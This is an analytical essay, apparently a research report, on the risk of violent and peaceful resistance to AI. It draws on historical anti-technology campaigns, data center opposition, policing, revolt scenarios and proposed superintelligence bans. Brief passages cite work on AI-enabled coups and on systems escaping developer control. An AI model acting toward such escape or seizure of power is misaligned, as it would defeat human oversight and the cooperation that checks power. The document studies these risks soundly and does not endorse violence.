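Most of the attackers targeted property. The ELF and ALF killed nobody in 239 arsons and bombings, and ETA killed one person for about every 49 listed attacks in its Lemóniz campaign. Kaczynski, who targeted people, killed one for about every five attacks. De Cauwer and colleagues similarly found that, among attackers of the nuclear industry worldwide, separatists and jihadists caused most of the deaths, while antinuclear extremists mostly attacked installations and building sites.

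The early attacks over AI don't follow this pattern. In the two clearest cases, both in April 2026, attackers targeted the homes of an executive and a city councilor. Private homes also made up 41 percent of the ELF's targets, but those were mostly new houses that the ELF objected to as urban sprawl, and the attackers weren't trying to kill the owners.

Lone attackers were less important than Kaczynski's fame suggests. Only 5.3 percent of the convicted ELF and ALF attackers acted alone, counting each person once per offense. Most belonged to informal cells of friends and acquaintances. The true share of loners may be higher, because police made an arrest in only about a third of the incidents and someone who tells nobody is harder to catch. But lone attackers were also rare in the worldwide nuclear data, where they were responsible for eight of 91 incidents, seven of them by one man in Japan.

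A few people can also carry out many attacks. Chermak and colleagues found 59 convicted offenders, seven of whom had taken part in at least seven attacks each. Few of the offenders had any record of legal protest, so police who watched the protesters would have missed most of them. The most active attackers of all belonged to an organization that already existed. Bass and Jenkins thought that antinuclear violence was worse in Western Europe than in the United States because Europe had more political terrorism overall. By that reasoning, the danger to AI companies depends partly on whether established extremists take up the cause, as well as on how many people dislike AI.

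### What stopped the technologies

Lemóniz is the only one of these cases in which violence clearly helped to stop a large project. START, the research consortium that maintains the terrorism database, says that the attacks contributed to the plant's abandonment. The physical damage was minor. López Romo puts direct losses at 2.1 billion pesetas, about 1 percent of the 200 billion that the Auñamendi Encyclopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* says had gone into the project. Fear did more to stop the project than the damage did. After Ryan's murder, ETA sent death threats to 33 technicians, and engineers and office staff stayed away for about a year. Some had just returned when ETA killed Pascual, and work stopped again.

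The killings also turned many Basques against ETA. Ryan's murder led to a general strike, the first ever against ETA, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia. The plant also faced public doubts about its safety and disagreement between the Spanish and Basque governments, according to Wikipedia's *Lemóniz Nuclear Power Plant*. The Socialists, who won the national election of October 1982, had promised a moratorium on new nuclear plants. In 1984 they imposed one nationwide, including at sites that ETA had never attacked.

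ETA's campaign probably mattered because it delayed Lemóniz until a government came to power that was willing to abandon it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* described the plant as practically finished, and before Pascual's death Iberduero had hoped to start it in the summer of 1983. If the plant had already been running in 1984, it might well have survived a moratorium on new ones.

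Mostly peaceful opponents achieved as much as violent ones, with less harm. At Deba, another Basque site, a local commission and the town councils stopped Iberduero from starting construction of its planned plant. In France, the government finished the reactors at Golfech and Creys-Malville despite the attacks. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, it gave up a planned plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, where residents had resisted with mass protests and clashes with police.

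Legal restrictions were also the main obstacle to GM crops. European governments approved no new ones for about five years from the late 1990s, and France stopped farmers from planting the main variety in 2008. Sabotage made research more expensive. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer and his colleagues calculated that every euro spent on research in Swiss field trials required another 78 cents for security. Such costs gave researchers good reason to work elsewhere. Meanwhile, farmers in the Americas planted GM crops on a vast scale.

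### The cases that are missing

The table includes only cases that involved an attack, so we can't use it to estimate how often unpopular technologies provoke violence. Many technologies have met wide opposition but little or no violence.

- Austria built a nuclear plant and never switched it on, because voters rejected it in a referendum in 1978. The historian Astrid Mignon Kirchhof notes that protests abroad had helped to inspire the vote.
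- The French state electricity company planned a plant on the lower Loire in 1974, moved it 15 kilometers downstream after local opposition, and abandoned it in 1997. *La centrale nucléaire du Carnet* follows the dispute mainly through elected officials and protesters.
- The United States Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign over its noise and cost.
- Dozens of countries banned the cloning of human beings after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997.
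- Opponents of adding fluoride to drinking water have fought it for more than seventy years, mostly in local votes and in court.

Adding these five cases to the six would reduce the share with a sustained campaign from four in six to four in eleven, and the share with deaths from two in six to two in eleven. No rule determines where the list should end. More peaceful cases would reduce the shares further, but the list also omits violent ones. *Computer Center Sabotage, 1968–1971* (Larson, 2023) describes how about 150 students seized a computer at New York University and demanded $100,000 in bail money for jailed Black Panthers. If abortion counts as a technology, the list also omits a campaign that has killed at least eleven people in the United States.

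Part of this problem no longer applies to AI. People have already attacked AI companies and their supporters, so the useful comparison is with other technologies that people have attacked, which excludes the peaceful cases. But isolated attacks are still easier to forget than sustained campaigns. If someone burned a single wind turbine in 1985 and nobody else did the same, no historian is likely to have written about it, whereas a campaign of several years leaves court records and books. Four sustained campaigns out of six is therefore probably too high a rate, even for technologies that have suffered an attack.

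The same bias makes the absence of mass revolts more informative. Thousands of people fighting over a technology would be hard to forget, yet even a list chosen for its violence contains no such case. The closest case in the worldwide nuclear data is a 2003 protest against a planned waste site at Buan, South Korea, which left 60 police officers and protesters injured but stayed local. However, a list that began in 1811 instead of 1970 would include two mass revolts, by the Luddites and the Swing rioters.

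### Whether AI belongs in this class

The case for including AI is that its opponents already resemble the people in the table. Residents fight data centers much as the Basques fought Lemóniz, with marches and appeals to town councils, while a few strangers turn to guns or fire. Opponents of Lemóniz also feared catastrophe. An activist in the Basque antinuclear committees told López Romo that ETA's killings were a necessary lesser evil compared with a nuclear accident, whose effects would last for thousands of years. Someone who thinks an attack on an AI company could prevent human extinction reasons in much the same way. Tens of thousands of Basques shared the fear of an accident, and ETA was ready to recruit them, but there was no mass revolt over the plant.

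AI is not the first technology to affect most jobs. Computers did so within a few decades, and the violence against them came from scattered radicals, such as a small group of saboteurs in Toulouse and Ted Kaczynski in Montana.

But none of the six campaigns was mainly about work. Computers changed most jobs slowly enough for people to retrain or retire, and they created many new occupations. If AI replaced workers much faster, it would give far more people a personal reason to fight than a power station or a field of maize did. AI could also unite groups that earlier technologies angered separately, such as laid-off workers, neighbors of data centers and people who fear extinction.

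Unlike the makers of earlier technologies, the heads of leading AI companies have warned that their technology could cause mass unemployment and even extinction. Nuclear companies, for example, insisted that their plants were safe, so their opponents had to persuade the public that the experts were wrong. People who fear AI can instead rely on the companies' own warnings. This could make violence easier to justify, though it also helps peaceful campaigners, who can quote the warnings to legislators.

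The objection about jobs is the stronger of the two, but it depends on job losses that have not happened yet. For now, the six cases are similar enough to AI to use in forecasting what lone attackers and small groups might do. If AI quickly put millions of people out of work, these cases would be of little use for estimating the risk of a mass revolt, and the English farm laborers' revolt of 1830 would be a better comparison.

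## What makes scattered violence grow or fade

Attacks on machines in England grew into mass revolts twice, in 1811 and 1830, but none of the six campaigns against technology since 1970 did. Small differences can determine whether scattered violence grows or fades. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person will start alone, another needs one rioter to go first, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, nobody follows the first.

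A pollster would find almost the same opinions in both crowds. The small number of attacks over AI so far therefore doesn't prove that a mass revolt is far off. Events that change many people's readiness to join at the same time matter more. Sudden unemployment could make people readier, while a peaceful campaign that is winning could make them less ready.

### Peaceful victories over data centers

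Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Over the same three months, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 (Fortune, 2026). The pace slowed in the second quarter, when opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion and the number of groups reached 843, with at least one in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 projects still equaled more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

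The totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its detailed reports, so it has some reason to make the opposition look important.

Votes are firmer evidence. On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local contests about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40, Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, four of them to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Opponents probably held many of these votes where they expected to win, and nine of the 40 results were on non-binding questions. But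 the choice of towns alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided margin.

Officials have also begun to restrict data centers before any developer proposes one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where nobody had proposed a specific project. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in the year, and New York later began a statewide moratorium on the largest centers. Texas's Republican governor paused new connections to the power grid. Because both parties have imposed limits, opponents in most places do not have to wait for a change of government to get them.

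Data centers became an issue in the national elections too. *NBC exit poll* (2026), from the data center trade publication DCD, reports that 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. DCD's *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) credits the issue with helping Democrats to big wins. That effect is harder to establish, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in September Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that the issue decides races.

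People with other complaints about AI have also had some success. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, went on strike and won contract rules on how studios may use AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. California passed a law that year requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar one. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, although bereaved relatives are among the people Veilleux-Lepage thought might turn to violence.

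Some evidence suggests that outlets like these end violent campaigns. *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a RAND Corporation study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, examined 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the groups that had ended without splintering, 43 percent had joined the political process, police had broken up 40 percent, 10 percent had won, and armies had defeated 7 percent. But groups that join politics usually have narrow demands, which fits the neighbors of a data center better than people who want to abolish industry or expect AI to kill everyone.

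Peaceful success doesn't stop every attacker either. The shooting at the Indianapolis councilor's home came six days after the best quarter ever for opponents of data centers. In the Basque Country, the largest antinuclear marches in the region's history took place while ETA was bombing the Lemóniz plant. A winning movement mostly reduces the number of people who would follow an attacker, and that effect depends on the victories lasting. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the federal government also overrode the local bans of 2026, many thousands of people would learn that their votes had not counted, much as the Nottingham knitters did in 1778.

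### Whether violence would help the cause

Some opponents of AI may reject violence only because they think it would fail. The best-known evidence for that belief comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a country. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed much of the gap to size. Nonviolent campaigns averaged about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as violent ones, because old people, parents and cautious people can join a march or a boycott. Large crowds also make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

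Chenoweth later found that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, but has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising. In the United States, 3.5 percent is about 12 million people. The 843 groups opposing data centers would need an average of about 14,000 active members each to reach that number.

Critics have challenged the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), argued that many "nonviolent" campaigns included rioting, and that these were no less successful than strictly peaceful ones. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots in undemocratic countries often preceded political reform. Organizers may also choose violence when the odds are already poor, which would lower its success rate regardless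 of how effective violence is. Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful too. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of those since 2010 had succeeded, although the figure for violent campaigns had fallen to 8 percent.

The criticisms weaken the case for strict nonviolence more than they strengthen the case for killing, because a crowd that throws stones at police is very different from a man who shoots at an executive's house. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) found that 28 terrorist groups achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. The comparison with campaigns against dictators is also loose, because most opponents of AI want a policy, not a new government, and live in countries where they can vote for it.

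Violence could still help a movement indirectly if it made the moderates look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group that campaigned for animal rights or against climate change. Some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when they only held extreme opinions. The comparison made the moderate group seem less radical to participants.

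In six experiments that Feinberg and Willer reported with Chloe Kovacheff in 2020, however, people who read about extreme protests felt they had less in common with the protesters and became less supportive of the movement. The two papers are compatible, because radicals can damage a cause while helping the moderates within it. Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that violence reduces support. Riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016 while a survey was under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support for the 15M movement, which many people associated with the rioters, was about 12 percentage points lower among those who answered after the riots began than among those who answered before.

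Moderates therefore benefit from radicals only if the public can tell the two apart, which gives peaceful groups a practical reason to keep their distance. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, asks its protesters to remain peaceful and obey the law. Stop AI, a smaller group in California, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but it also forbids violence. In November 2025 it announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The rule against violence didn't change his mind, but it gave his colleagues a clear reason to report him. They expelled him and warned the police, and OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside.

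### Job losses and a deadly accident

RANE, a security-risk intelligence company, published a forecast in September 2025, before the attacks of 2026. It called job losses the most predictable source of anger and expected at least some of those affected to turn to violence. It also expected AI to cause fatal accidents, for which some people would seek revenge. It considered mass-casualty attacks unlikely but expected that someone would eventually attempt an assassination over AI. Prosecutors allege such an attempt in April 2026. RANE was less sure how the violence would develop. It might rise briefly and subside, continue for years at a low level, or come in waves. In each case, RANE expected loose cells and lone attackers to carry it out.

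Unemployment is less closely linked to violence than most people assume. After a textile mill closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around 1930, almost every family lost its income. Researchers who moved there expected anger but found mostly apathy. People borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political clubs, although they had far more free time. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), by Eli Berman and colleagues, compared districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found fewer attacks on the government where unemployment was higher. This may be because poor people will sell information to the authorities for less money.

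Other studies do find a link. Armin Falk, Andreas Kuhn and Josef Zweimüller (2011) found that right-wing extremist crime in German states rose with unemployment. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in Europe between 1919 and 2008. Unrest clearly rose when governments cut spending, and a weak economy did not explain the increase. This fits what Caprettini and Voth found about the Swing riots in English parishes with generous poor relief. The way a government treats people who lose their jobs may matter as much as the number of jobs lost.

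Greece after 2009 is perhaps the closest thing to a modern test. Unemployment passed 27 percent, more than half of young workers had no job, and the government cut spending deeply. Hundreds of thousands protested, rioters fought the police for years, and in May 2010 arsonists killed three workers in an Athens bank. A neo-Nazi party entered parliament, and later a left-wing party won power on a promise to end the cuts. But there was no mass revolt by the standard used here, because the police contained the riots and people expressed most of their anger through elections. Spain had similar unemployment and less violence.

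Unlike the Greek crisis, mass job loss to AI would give workers a visible culprit who was getting richer, which could make violence more likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier victims of automation. He adds that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI really caused it. On the other hand, professionals usually have savings, careers to protect and other ways to be heard, such as lawsuits, so they may be less inclined to riot.

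An accident could turn opinion even faster than job losses, because news of a disaster spreads within minutes, while job losses take months to add up. Past disasters suggest that most of the response would be lawful. A leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the survivors marched and went to court for decades. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, large crowds demonstrated in Washington, and regulators tightened the rules. An AI accident might provoke more violence than these disasters did if people believed that something worse would follow and that the companies would carry on regardless.

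### Policing "anti-tech extremism"

Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* gives more detail on the internal warnings about "anti-tech extremism" that Wired revealed in May 2026. New York City police intelligence officers warned that AI could lead to "large-scale protests" and violent extremism within five years, grouping a constitutional right with a crime. Officials in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists might scout technology facilities. Critics told Wired that some of the agencies' listed warning signs, such as taking photographs or attending demonstrations, are things ordinary protesters do.

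The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that police in the city, in their bulletin on data centers, cited posts about burning the centers down, some of them from a local anti-capitalist blog. The police expressed "medium confidence" in a threat to data centers in the region but admitted they had no specific information about any plan. They also predicted "more disruptive First Amendment activity", which describes free speech as disruptive. A police spokesman said such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize lawful activity as criminal.

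Companies are monitoring activists too. Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, writes that Anthropic tracks activists near its executives and protests near its buildings. He relied on job postings and interviews with senior security officials at the company. He also writes that Anthropic tries to predict incidents and in some cases reports people to the police before any crime. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

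The case for monitoring is reasonable. Police who refuse to read what potential attackers write cannot protect the people on a list like the one the suspect in the Altman case allegedly carried. Judging by Jones and Libicki's figures, ordinary police work also ends a large share of violent campaigns. Employers have a duty to keep their staff safe, and anyone may read a public post.

The case for prediction is much weaker. Suppose one in 100,000 activists will attack someone, and a company has a tool, far more accurate than any real one, that identifies 99 percent of future attackers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. The tool would flag about 1,000 harmless people for every attacker. If the company reported everyone flagged, nearly all the time police spent on those reports would go to investigating innocent people.

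Critics of the label argue that treating opponents as extremists helps to create extremists. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that community opposition to corporations is "not a breeding ground for terrorism" but fertile ground for democracy. Research on repression partly supports this argument. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British measures against violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Most had no clear effect or were followed by more attacks, and only one, a huge deployment of troops in 1972, clearly reduced attacks. The political scientist Christian Davenport notes that decades of studies have found every possible effect of repression on dissent, from ending it to increasing it. Overwhelming force can stop violence, as it did in England in 1812, but measures harsh enough to anger people and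 too weak to stop them are the most dangerous.

Washington may be moving toward measures of that kind. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that President Trump posted in September 2026 that opposition to AI was a treasonous conspiracy tracing back to China. The same month, the Justice Department warned that anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals, even at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning did not name any particular protests, so its connection to AI is Klippenstein's inference. Experts told PolitiFact that Trump's claim about China was exaggerated. If prosecutors charged people for protesting against a data center, they would punish the form of opposition that is least dangerous and has so far worked best.

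### Three imagined conflicts

Writers who expect a large conflict over AI disagree about who would fight. The bloodiest scenario comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a war late in this century over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" regard building them as humanity's highest purpose, almost as a religion. "Terrans" think no benefit could justify the risk of extinction. The Terrans have to strike before the machines exist, because afterward it would be too late, and the Cosmists arm themselves because they know this. De Garis expected the weapons of that time to kill billions of people.

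The war De Garis described is almost exactly Herbert's, since people fight each other over a ban and the machines have not yet taken part. He also saw that compromise would be hard if each side thought a single defeat would be permanent. But he was too quick to infer war from opinion. He reported that his audiences split about evenly when he asked which side they were on, but raising a hand at a lecture doesn't show a willingness to fight. Millions of people already hold something like the Terran view, and nearly all of them want regulation or a treaty.

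Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, divides society by income instead of belief. As AI spreads, he suggests, employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who live off the industry could form a rich and influential "AI-loyalist" bloc. People for whom AI mainly means lost work and control could form a bloc of "anti-AI radicals", and each would define itself against the other. He criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as onlookers who never resist, and thinks a smooth slide into a society run by machines is unlikely "without attempts at significant revolt". He expects the outcome to vary by country, because Europe's welfare states could soften the losses and China's government could suppress or control the reaction.

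Jedlička's scenario is a more believable starting point than de Garis's, because people organize around their livelihoods more often than around a philosophy of the cosmos. But Jedlička offers the two blocs as a possibility and does not estimate how likely they are. Many people would also belong to both, which would make a civil conflict harder to start because they would be less sure which side they were on. A nurse, for example, might use AI at work, own shares in chip companies through her pension, and have a brother who lost his job to a chatbot.

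The philosopher Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, expects people to divide over whether AI is sentient, meaning able to feel pain or pleasure. In 2024 he warned of "social ruptures" between people who think that others are cruelly exploiting AI systems and people who think the first group is deluded. Jedlička's paper suggests that this division could intensify as AI enters child care, friendship and the care of the old, because some people will grow attached to it while others will resist what feels like an intrusion on their freedom. People who believe that a machine can suffer would see smashing it as assault.

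Earlier disputes about which beings deserve moral concern give some idea of how far this might go. In the United States, disputes over animal rights and abortion both led to violent campaigns but not to mass revolt. The dispute over slavery ended in a civil war, but by then whole states depended on slavery for their wealth and had governments, tax revenue and militias to defend it.

### What a revolt would need

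The conditions that turned the dispute over slavery into a war resemble those found in other civil wars. James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Measures of grievance, such as inequality and lack of democracy, predicted these wars poorly. The best predictors were conditions that favor rebels, including poverty, a weak state, political instability and mountains to hide in. They estimated that a country poorer than 90 percent of the others had an 18 percent chance of civil war within ten years, while a country richer than 90 percent had a 1 percent chance. Nearly all the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Both countries have strong states, and the United States is also wealthy.

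Grievances can matter more than Fearon and Laitin found when the aggrieved people already share an identity. Lars-Erik Cederman and his colleagues have shown that ethnic groups that a government excludes from power are much more likely to rebel. People who have lost jobs to AI share no language, region or religion, and they can vote.

Rebels also need weapons, money, and an organization that survives arrests. Above all, they need part of the ruling elite or the army to change sides or stand aside. Katharine Chorley, in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), argued that no uprising can defeat a modern army that the government can use at full strength. The table applies these conditions to the three scenarios.

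| What rebels need | De Garis's Terrans | Jedlička's anti-AI radicals | Birch's opposed camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Peaceful campaign groups only; would need parties or governments | Unions and professional bodies could provide it | Small campaign groups |
| Money | The richest people in AI are on the other side | Members would be losing their incomes | Donations, enough for protest |
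| Weapons | Would need part of an army | Private guns, in the United States | Private guns, in the United States |
| Split in the elite or army | Possible if officials come to fear extinction | Possible if many professionals and officials lose their positions | Unlikely unless parties or churches take sides |

Of the shortages, weapons matter least in the United States, where civilians own close to 400 million guns. Every column lacks a divided elite, though Jedlička's scenario comes closest to having one. The historian Peter Turchin argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when they produce more ambitious, educated people than they have positions for, because disappointed members of the elite lead revolts that poorer people join. If AI removed a large share of the jobs graduates expect, it would create many such people within a few years. Other historians doubt that the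 past is as regular as Turchin's models require, but lawyers, journalists and officers have led many revolutions.

The elite could also split between levels of government. States and towns already restrict data centers while the federal administration promotes them. If a governor used state police to close a center that the federal government had ordered to stay open, both sides would already have organization, money and weapons. Courts have settled almost all such conflicts since 1865, and nothing suggests that either side wants a fight. But a war over AI could start this way without a popular uprising, so the rarity of attacks does little to rule it out.

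### Whether AI makes revolt harder

There is evidence that governments can use AI effectively against their opponents. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later protests. A machine-breaker today would need to avoid facial recognition as well as the cameras and phone records that police already use.

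AI could eventually matter even more by replacing the people who carry out repression. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that rulers have always had to keep some of their subjects content because they needed workers to tax and soldiers to obey. A government with AI workers and AI security forces would not need to. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, similarly warns that machines could remove the need for human cooperation, which has stopped many seizures of power. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds that include their relatives. If machines replaced those soldiers, Chorley's main condition for a successful revolt would disappear.

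Jedlička objects that Kulveit and his colleagues assume that AI security forces will hold off a revolt. He is right that this claim needs an argument, and the argument depends partly on timing. Governments already have cameras and software, but they still rely on human police and soldiers, who have families and jobs to lose. As long as they do, a mass revolt could split those forces. People who foresee AI replacing human police and soldiers may conclude that they have to act before the change is complete, as Butler's professor did about his machines.

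Dependence on AI has less predictable effects. The more a country relies on AI to move food, run hospitals and pay wages, the more damage a few saboteurs can do and the more pressure they can put on its government. But this reliance also turns neighbors against the saboteurs. Villagers in Nottinghamshire protected the Luddites partly because a broken stocking frame hurt only the hosier who owned it. If saboteurs cut off a data center that a hospital uses to read its scans, the patients would have good reason to report them.

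## Banning advanced AI, and the force a ban might need

Opponents of AI could win a national ban on advanced AI peacefully, without a revolt. Several groups are already seeking a ban through Congress, the courts and a proposed treaty, and voters in some towns have banned data centers. A worldwide ban would be harder to keep because one country could undo it. Some supporters think governments should be ready to defend such a ban with military force.

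### What the proposals would forbid

Most of the proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a short statement calling for a ban on it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories, and AI Safety Newsletter reports more than 50,000 signatories in total. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

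The most detailed proposal for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction. The newest attempt is a lawsuit that the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco in November 2026.

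| Proposal | Who could not do what | For how long | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Nobody could develop superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No person or company could develop or deploy superintelligence; work on other advanced AI would pause | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new agency has rules in place | The new federal agency |
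| MIRI's draft treaty | No one in a member country could train large models or do research that leads toward superintelligence | No end date; possibly decades | The United States, China and an international technical body |
| November 2026 lawsuit | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business could not develop or deploy new models | As long as a court order lasted | The court |

A ban's reach would depend on how it defines superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might cover products already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model the day Sanders announced his plan, and the company's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*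 (2026). The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a strict reading of the definition could force companies to delete models that millions of people use.

People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. An earlier Sanders bill, *S. 4214* (2026), would stop construction of new data centers nationwide until Congress passed AI safeguards. Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump favors rapid AI development and could veto a ban.

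MIRI's treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, which avoids disputes over how intelligent the system is. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Some existing models were trained with more operations than the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using the models they already have.

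To prevent secret training, the treaty would let nobody keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Each H100 performs at most about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so even at full speed 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit:

10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

They would pass the lower limit in about a week, so small violations would be much easier to hide.

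Limits on chips would also weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training, and would have governments interview AI researchers and track where they work.

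The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's demand. But the council would act only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on whistleblowers, spies and routine monitoring of chips. A member could withdraw with a year's notice if it gave up or disabled its large AI clusters.

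The lawsuit relies on existing law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits accuse the companies of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. In the complaint, they quote the companies' own executives on the danger. They also object that no other industry may treat its unsafe products "as inevitable", according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No court had ruled by mid-November.

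A judge may hesitate to halt a whole industry under a state consumer law, but lawsuits have already had some effect. In September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company then paused training its most capable models until it had added safeguards. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. Companies have a good reason to want governments to set the pace, because they are being sued both for refusing to stop and for allegedly slowing down together.

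Many people in the industry want AI development to slow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both think development should slow. But each company loses ground if it slows alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners betray each other although both would do better by staying silent.

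Governments have the same problem. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "super intelligence dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The name makes the agreement sound more ambitious than it is, because the two presidents had decided to call all AI "super intelligence". A few days earlier, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, had judged that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible.

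### Writers for and against a Butlerian Jihad

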